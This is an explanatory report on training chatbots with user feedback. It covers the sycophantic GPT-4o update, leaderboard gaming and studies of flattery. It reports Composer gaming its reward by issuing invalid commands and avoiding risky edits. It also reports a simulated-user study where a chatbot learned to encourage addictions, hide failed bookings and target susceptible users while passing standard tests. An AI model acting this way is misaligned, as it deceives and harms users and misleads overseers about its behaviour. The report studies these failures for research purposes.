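Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public and tested increased engagement over the baseline, by up to 19.4% on the project's measure of depth. These gains are weak evidence about the effect of live signals, because the versions differed in many other ways, including image generation. The annotators also ranked answers by how engaging they were, so replacing users with paid raters did not change the goal of training.

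Programming offers better signals, because people find out fairly soon whether code works. In Composer's A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor also trains Tab, which suggests code as people type, on their reactions to its suggestions. The company says that a new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people typed about as much as before, they accepted nearly the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01) with fewer interruptions. That seems to benefit users, although an accepted suggestion can still contain a bug.

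Even when trained on live users' reactions, Composer learned to exploit gaps in its reward. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which it issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward could not penalise code it had not written. The rate of editing fell steeply until the team changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to exploit its reward with real users than in a simulation, and that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. They found both problems, which supports the first point. The second depends on the reward capturing what users want, and the developer still needs to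 establish that.

### What a chatbot learned from simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what could go wrong if users reward answers that harm them. They used language models to simulate users because testing on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Another copy of Llama usually simulated the user, but they used GPT-4o-mini in one setting where Llama was not realistic enough.

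Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot held conversations that began from situations written in advance by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 128,000 in all.
2. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. KTO updated the chatbot on those labels, and the updated chatbot held the next round of conversations.

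The team repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. There were four settings:

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit and leave out its dangers |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see that | To claim success, to talk the user out of booking, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
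| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid notice. The booking setting closely resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an agent that hides a failed installation, and training had the effect their theory predicts. Similar behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

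### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues tested the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. Some were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and rated encouragement highly, while others were independent and preferred sound advice. The chatbot could see notes about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with everyone else.

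The formula for the ideal result of RLHF shows how this can happen. It applies to each prompt separately, and here the prompt includes the notes on the user. In an invented example, 5% of a chatbot's answers encourage a harmful habit, and 2% of users are susceptible. Susceptible users give a harmful answer a reward of 2, and other users give it −2. Everyone gives sound advice 0. Training at β = 1 raises the share of harmful answers to 28% for susceptible users and cuts it to 0.7% for the rest. Over all users the share falls from 5% to 1.3%, so a developer who looked only at the average would see a safer chatbot. If the chatbot could not tell the groups apart, harmful answers would have an average reward of −1.92 and would become rare for everyone.

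In the experiments, the chatbot could learn to identify susceptible users even when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible. When half the users were susceptible and favourite colour was the only visible difference between the groups, it learned to treat people who liked red, but not those who liked blue, as susceptible. When the opening messages were identical, it had to judge from the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

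### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models a test for toxic language and two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, one about suggested answers to quiz questions and the other about feedback on texts. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the starting model.

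The tests miss the behaviour partly because they contain no gullible user in difficulty to trigger it. They also measure other things, so a chatbot can encourage someone to gamble and still answer quiz questions correctly. The harmful behaviour carried over from the situations used in training to new topics within a setting, and sometimes to other settings. For example, the model trained to give advice on actions also lied about bookings.

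The team did have some success using a language model as a judge when the harm was obvious, as in therapy talk and politics. This method required conversations like those in the training data, which the developer has but an outside tester usually does not.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning is weak evidence of any intent to manipulate, because the instructions pushed the model very hard to state its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

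### Safety data and a model as judge

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues added comparisons from HH-RLHF and a second safety dataset, which together made up as much as 75% of the training data. Scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests did improve, which could give a developer false confidence.

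The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy talk and politics, GPT-4o-mini caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

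In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The judge had access to the failed booking, and its instructions classed hiding an error from the user as deceptive, but it often let these replies through. A user would eventually discover that a flight hadn't been booked, but might never realise that the chatbot had talked them out of booking to avoid admitting an error.

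### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and users who follow harmful advice have a good experience and rate the chatbot higher for it. The researchers wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

Real users also give feedback much less often. Every simulated conversation got a rating, while users of Meta's assistant send a heart on about one message in a thousand. If 2% of users are susceptible and react as often as anyone else, a million messages would contain about 20 hearts from them, and few of those would be for harmful advice. A billion messages would contain about 20,000, which might be enough. Users can reward harmful advice only if the chatbot sometimes gives it, and better safety training makes that rarer. A developer who combines several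 rewards, as Han and colleagues did, would also give users' approval much less influence than it had in the simulation.

Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter even if only a small minority of susceptible users reward answers that harm them. It seems likely that some users do. People may want validation, they react before the consequences arrive, they can't always see what the chatbot did, and a few may reward bad behaviour on purpose. The researchers also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which real raters approved more wrong answers after RLHF.

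The reply is strongest for the booking setting, where no user can see the failure, so the problem doesn't depend on users being gullible. It is more of a conjecture for therapy talk. The 2% result does show that a small group's reactions can affect the chatbot's behaviour even when most users react differently, provided that the chatbot can recognise the group and gets enough feedback from it. Chatbots that remember past conversations can recognise such a group more easily.

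The trials on real users neither confirm nor rule out harm of this kind. The goodbyes and the broken commands were common enough to show up in overall statistics, but harm confined to 2% of users might not be. Han and colleagues broke their results down by type of conversation and found the largest gains in companionship and relationship support, where some users may be unusually dependent on the chatbot. But they measured those gains in hearts, and users who had received harmful encouragement might have sent hearts too.

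## Deciding on release: why tests with users can approve a worse model

Before releasing an updated chatbot to everyone, a developer runs several checks, usually including a trial with a small group of users. If users' approval helped to train the update, a trial that measures approval is likely to favour it, whether or not its answers have become more useful.

### What each check can detect

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four groups of checks that the company ran on updates to ChatGPT.

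| Check | What the developer does | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Runs the model on stored questions about maths, coding, chat and personality | Lost abilities that the questions cover | Any behaviour for which nobody wrote a test |
| Hands-on testing | Has experienced staff talk to the model | A strange tone, or a problem nobody expected | Rare problems, and how common a problem is |
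| Safety tests | Tries to obtain dangerous help, and asks about subjects such as suicide | Known kinds of harm | Harm that comes from pleasing an ordinary user |
| A/B test | Gives the model to a small share of users | Changes in ratings, preferences and usage | Errors that users don't notice, and harm to a few people |

An A/B test assigns people to versions at random, so if the group with the new version comes back clearly more often, the new version very probably caused the difference. But the test doesn't show why those people came back.

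In early 2025, only some of these checks could stop a release at OpenAI. The safety tests could, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (making up facts) and deception, but used those results more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking for feedback on ideas for an outline and reading that her material was "amazing" and "a game-changer". OpenAI watched the reactions for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before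 a conversation, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version.

The update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of memory from past conversations and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

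Changes that look harmless individually can add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary reward puts a correction 0.5 ahead of an answer that agrees with the user's mistake, and each of three changes adds 0.2 to the agreeing answer's reward. If the chatbot starts equally likely to give either answer, training at β = 5 makes it agree 8% of the time with none of the changes, 18% with one, 38% with two and 62% with all three. A developer who tested each change alone would see a chatbot that still usually corrected its users.

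The checks on the finished update gave conflicting results. Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was following the automated tests and A/B results instead of the hands-on testers' judgment.

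The A/B test was also a less independent check than it may have seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating, among other measures, to decide whether users were better off with it. A better result could simply mean that training had raised the ratings, even if users were no better off.

There is little reason to doubt OpenAI's account of the added reward, the test results, the missing sycophancy test and the decision to launch, since it knows what it did. It is less certain about the cause, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post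 describes training the same update without the thumbs reward, which would show how much that reward contributed.

The system prompt may have contributed too. Goldman reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the updated model's prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". The version he said he extracted after the rollback included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". His claim is hard to verify, but OpenAI's first remedy was a new prompt.

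### The version that users came back to

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose this version. Engineers made many candidates, narrowed them to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, how often people returned had become an important measure at the company.

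Choosing a release based on user tests is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. If users respond well to flattery, the tests will tend to favour the most flattering candidate, even if the developer trained none of the candidates on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The return visits also complicate OpenAI's first explanation. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But whether users return each day is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and HH did better on that measure too. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People may also come back because they enjoy the praise.

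The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both can be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but even so, OpenAI would have had a more specific warning than a vague feeling among testers.

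After the release, OpenAI's most vocal users hated the version that A/B testers had liked. One user mocked the chatbot by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Such complaints don't establish what the average user thought. It is also possible that people accept praise for their own ideas and recognise it as flattery only when others get it too.

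The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March whose gains in maths, science and coding it wanted to keep. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though that count can't show how many would have happened with a less sycophantic version.

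OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give hands-on testing more weight, plan an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and publish fuller release notes.

The evidence that OpenAI kept these promises is mostly indirect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and that users could later choose among several personalities, as OpenAI's first post had said they would. These product changes don't establish whether an expert tester can now stop a release that users like. The incentive to please users remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT pointed employees to goals that included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

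A sycophancy test can also lose its value once developers train models to pass it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that training a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy that would be obvious.

### How public votes become a ranking

Developers also compare their models with competitors' on public leaderboards. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie.

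LMArena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, giving a score to each chatbot, where a reward model gives one to each answer. A win against a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win against a weak one. The method can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. On the leaderboard's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties, and a model with a 10-point lead just over 51%. A difference of several places can therefore mean very little to a user.

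In August 2024, the organisers tried to separate what a model says from how it presents it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four terms to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores, and each z measures how far the answers differ in one feature of style, such as length, headings, bold text or lists. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total for both answers. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The weights γ, like the scores, come from the votes, and account for the part of each result that style can predict.

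With this correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts. Length mattered far more than formatting. But the correction can deny a model credit it deserves, since an answer may be long because it explains its reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule this out.

In a later analysis, Arena added emoji and tone to its ranking formula, and used a language model to classify each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. When the formula allowed for tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7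 rose.

None of these corrections measures whether an answer is true or whether it agrees with a mistaken user. If the two answers about the Great Wall had the same length, format and tone, style control would leave the 60 votes for answer A unchanged.

### Private entries and the Llama 4 episode

A developer can also improve its chances of a high score by entering several models and releasing the one that does best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about 2 million votes and found that the LMArena leaderboard let developers test unreleased models without publishing all the scores. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google over three months. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

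The highest of several scores is partly the result of luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same small Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, and it is right that the gap is unremarkable. With margins of about 20 points on each score, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points roughly a quarter of the time.

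But small random errors matter more when a developer can choose among many entries. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. LMArena estimates a gain of around 11 points from 50 entries with 3,000 votes each, and says that it disappears as new votes come in. The simulations by Singh and colleagues don't settle how large the gain is. Their paper gives about 100 points for 10 entries in one place and about 50 points for 20 entries in another, and LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers chose.

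Collecting new votes corrects for a lucky score, but the model was still chosen for what voters like. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered strong candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. LMArena argues that it is good for developers to find their best model this way. That is true if the model voters prefer also serves users best. If voters favour cheerful answers, choosing among 27 versions by their votes will favour cheerfulness, and another 10,000 votes will confirm the choice.

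Training on data from the leaderboard can also help. Singh and colleagues tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the leaderboard's users, their win rates against a Llama model of similar size were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of one test. LMArena replies that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, not human voters, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain on the leaderboard itself. The flat MMLU scores are ambiguous, because a chatbot can get better at answering requests without learning more facts.

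Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score, including those of private entries, and to limit how many private models a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena replied that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and lets any developer submit private models if there is capacity. It also planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The new votes would correct for lucky scores, but the public still wouldn't know how many versions a developer had tried. Willison considered that number a valuable signal of how well the developer builds models.

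The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed that a ranking can mislead even when the votes are genuine. Meta's announcement cited a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* notes that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" rather than the model people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version dropped to fifth with style control, and the standard version later entered the ranking in 32nd place. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

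LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, promised to update its policies, and said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Meta denied a separate accusation, that it had trained on test sets. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

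The drop from second to 32nd exaggerates the difference between the versions, because many models have nearly the same score. It also doesn't prove that the standard version was less useful, since some older models ranked above widely used versions of Claude at the time. But anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its rank was relying on votes for a different version.

### Reading a mixed A/B result

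Suppose a developer gives 20,000 randomly chosen users a new version of its chatbot for two weeks and compares them with 20,000 who keep the old one. These results are invented, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up share (one rating from each of 5,000 users per group) | 80% | 84% | +4 ± 1.5 |
| Users who return in the second week | 50.0% | 51.5% | +1.5 ± 1.0 |
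| Correct answers (experts check 1,000 per group) | 90% | 87% | −3 ± 2.8 |

Users who rated answers gave the new version a thumbs-up more often than the old one. But three quarters of users rated nothing, and the new version may have changed who chose to rate, so the developer can't assume that everyone liked it better.

The data on return visits cover all 40,000 users. Because the assignment was random, the developer can conclude that the new version probably brought back about 300 people who would otherwise have stayed away, but not that they got more help.

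The fall in accuracy is the most worrying result but also the least certain. It only just exceeds its margin of error, and each group wrote its own prompts. If people trusted the new version with harder questions, its accuracy could fall even though it was no worse at answering any particular question.

All three figures are averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a group of 20,000, that would be about 14 people, too few to affect any number in the table.

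To find out whether the new version is less accurate, the developer can take several thousand opening messages that users sent before the trial and have both versions answer every one. Experts then check the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and score the messages in which the user is mistaken separately. If these make up 10% of the total, the overall fall from 90% to 87% could mean that accuracy on them dropped from 72% to 42%, while accuracy on everything else stayed at 92%. The developer can then rewrite those messages as neutral questions and run both versions again. If the new version answers the neutral questions correctly, its earlier errors came from the user's stated belief rather than a lack of knowledge.

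If the two versions are equally accurate on the same messages, the fall in accuracy probably came from harder questions or chance, and it is no longer a reason to hold back the release. If the new version does worse mainly on messages where users are mistaken, the extra thumbs-up ratings and visits don't justify releasing it, because users may have been rewarding its errors.

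## Checking whether users got what they wanted

In the hypothetical A/B test, only the experts who checked the answers found signs that the new version was worse. A thumbs-up records how an answer seemed to someone when they read it. Whether it helped them also depends on what they did with it and on facts they may not have known.

Suppose that, on the evening before the school talk, the user who wants a line about the Great Wall gives a thumbs-up to answer A, which falsely says the wall is visible from the Moon. To find out whether A served that user, a researcher could look for several kinds of evidence.

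| Evidence | What the researcher would ask |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Can anyone see the Wall from the Moon? |
| Learning | What does the user believe about it a month later? |
| Decisions | Did the user put the line in the talk? |
| Relations with others | Do the teacher and the class trust the user less afterwards? |
| Regret | Once the user knows the facts, would they rather have had answer B? |

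Checking whether an answer was correct and checking whether the user regrets relying on it can give different results. A user who repeats a false answer in class will never regret it if nobody there knows better. Wen and colleagues checked correctness. Other researchers have since looked at users' decisions, their relations with others and their regret.

### Why people choose things they don't want

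The Great Wall user likes the wrong answer because they lack a fact. But people also choose things they know they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Refilling the bowl may make things worse, because the guest may have been hoping someone would take the chips away. If the guest had eaten a bowl of salad instead, refilling it would probably be fine.

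They apply the idea to a feed of posts or videos. Their model divides the user into an impulsive part, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a part that thinks ahead, whose wishes count as what the user really wants. Each item is worth v while the user is still interested and nothing once they have had enough. It also takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the user still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item appeals to the impulsive part, and then the user goes on to the next item whether they want it or not. It follows that, on average,

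items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = v/(1 − q) − W × items viewed

as long as the visit is worthwhile overall. The first fraction counts the items the user wanted, and the second counts those they viewed after they had had enough. Here are some invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Version of the feed | q | p | Items wanted | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
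| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the average visit from six items to nine. A company that measured only the length of visits would rate them equally, although one makes the feed much more valuable to the user and the other removes most of its value. If p rose to 0.9, a visit would last 14 items and be worth −4. The part of the user that thinks ahead would then stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some heavy users suddenly quit. The company in their model wants users to be happy and isn't trying to exploit them, but it assumes that what they do shows what they want.

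The model describes feeds, and it explains little about a chatbot user who asks one question and leaves. It fits companion chatbots better, because a reply that ends with a question can keep a conversation going after the user has had enough. In Irvine and colleagues' trial at Chai, the replies chosen to keep people talking improved retention the least. The model would predict this if some of the extra conversation was unwanted.

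Kleinberg and colleagues still assume that each user has a true preference for the company to discover. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues question whether that should be the aim. They argue that preferences are a poor summary of what people value, and that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role, such as general assistant, and that the people it affects have agreed on. People already judge teachers partly by such standards, since a good teacher marks a wrong answer wrong even if the pupil would prefer a tick. The hard part is getting people to agree on the standards, particularly for a product that some use as a search engine and others as a friend.

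### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared chatbots with people who give advice. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. It covers 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a version of GPT-4o from before the sycophantic update of April 2025. The team gave them three sets of text:

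- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from Reddit or a professional columnist
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong, all with a verdict against the poster
- 6,560 statements about conduct that could harm someone, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto documents for a university

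For the advice requests and the statements, GPT-4o judged whether each answer explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned, explicitly objected to it, or did neither. Two people who labelled a sample mostly agreed with each other, and with GPT-4o, on which answers affirmed and which objected. They agreed much less about the answers in between, so the team left those out of the main results. These are the results for the advice requests, averaged from the counts in the October 2025 preprint:

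| | People | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly affirmed the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly objected | 19% | 3% |
| Did neither | 68% | 72% |
| Affirmed, as a share of answers that did one or the other | 39% | 87% |

The last row is the source of a widely repeated figure. According to the paper's abstract, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the figure as "49 percent more likely than a human". Taken literally, this would mean that models affirm about 58% of the time when people affirm 39%. The models averaged 87%, which is about 48 percentage points higher than the human rate and 2.2 times as high. The 49 is probably the average of the percentage-point gaps for the three sets of text, which were 48, 51 and 47.

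The gap looks much smaller when the middle group is included. Models then affirmed 25% of the time and people 12%, which is still about twice as often but only 13 points apart. The difference in objections is larger, with people telling the asker they were wrong in about one answer in five and models in about one in thirty.

The result for the Reddit posts is harder to interpret. When the models had to give a one-word verdict, they cleared the poster in 51% of cases. The human figure is 0% only because the team selected posts where Reddit had judged against the poster. A model that guessed at random would also have cleared about half of them. To show that models lean towards the user, the team would also need to measure how often they blame posters whom Reddit had cleared.

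On the statements about harmful conduct, the models affirmed the action in 47% of the answers that took a side. The rate ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. There is no human comparison for these statements, but it is hard to see a good reason for a model to endorse conduct such as forging a signature.

### What happened when the chatbot took the user's side

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit, where users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either agreed with that judgment or said they were in the right. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The team had told GPT-4o to be polite and to treat the user's actions as either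 reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how participants whose actions the chatbot endorsed differed from those whose actions it condemned.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply |
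|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points | +9% |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to a person or to AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points | +15% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points | +9% |

In the first and third experiments, participants also trusted the endorsing chatbot 6 to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

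A warmer tone did not significantly change how far participants thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought AI had written it, but this belief made no significant difference to either measure. So telling users that they are talking to a machine would probably not protect them from its influence.

One possible explanation for the effect on amends is that the endorsing chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the critical chatbot did. This comes from an exploratory analysis of the conversations, which did not test whether the difference caused the effect.

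Random assignment makes the replies the likely cause of these differences, but the experiments had no neutral chatbot. They only compare people whose actions were endorsed with people whose actions were condemned, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from endorsement making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them doubt. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. They also found that GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversations without special instructions, endorsed users about as often as the endorsing chatbot did. An ordinary chatbot would therefore probably have had much the same effect as the endorsing one, at least at the time, but that doesn't make the condemning chatbot a fair standard for good advice.

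The live chat study also did not establish who was right in each conflict, and the team had deliberately asked for conflicts in which either side might have had a point. The critical chatbot condemned users' actions regardless of what they had done, so some of the people it made more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Being less willing to make amends is bad for someone who was at fault, but may be better for someone who wasn't. The study also measured intentions straight after the conversation, and did not follow up on whether anyone apologised or whether the relationship improved.

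The experiments do show that people rated the reply that took their side as better advice when they had only the reply to judge by. If they had recognised flattery, they might have marked it down. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three other experiments, in which participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chat described the two chatbots as objective or unbiased about equally often (7% and 8% of written comments). A developer can't use such users' ratings to judge whether an answer was fair.

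### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contained

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence, but researchers learn little from them about how often something happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and has access to the conversations.

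They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could tell the person that the forest is worthless scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above nature, or write them a public comment that doesn't reflect what they think.

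A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so the study mostly measures the potential for these things to happen, based on signs in the conversation. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, a case is severe if the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information. For value judgements and actions, a case is severe if the user systematically hands moral judgements or decisions over to the chatbot.

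Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for distorted value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. At the rate for beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software.

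The most common pattern in cases of distorted beliefs was sycophantic validation, where a user voiced a suspicion, such as that relatives or the police were watching them, and the chatbot confirmed it. The user then usually added to the story and asked for more confirmation. Chatbots invented claims themselves in only a minority of cases. Users also asked for moral verdicts ("am I wrong") and for messages to send to a partner, and they rarely pushed back on the answers.

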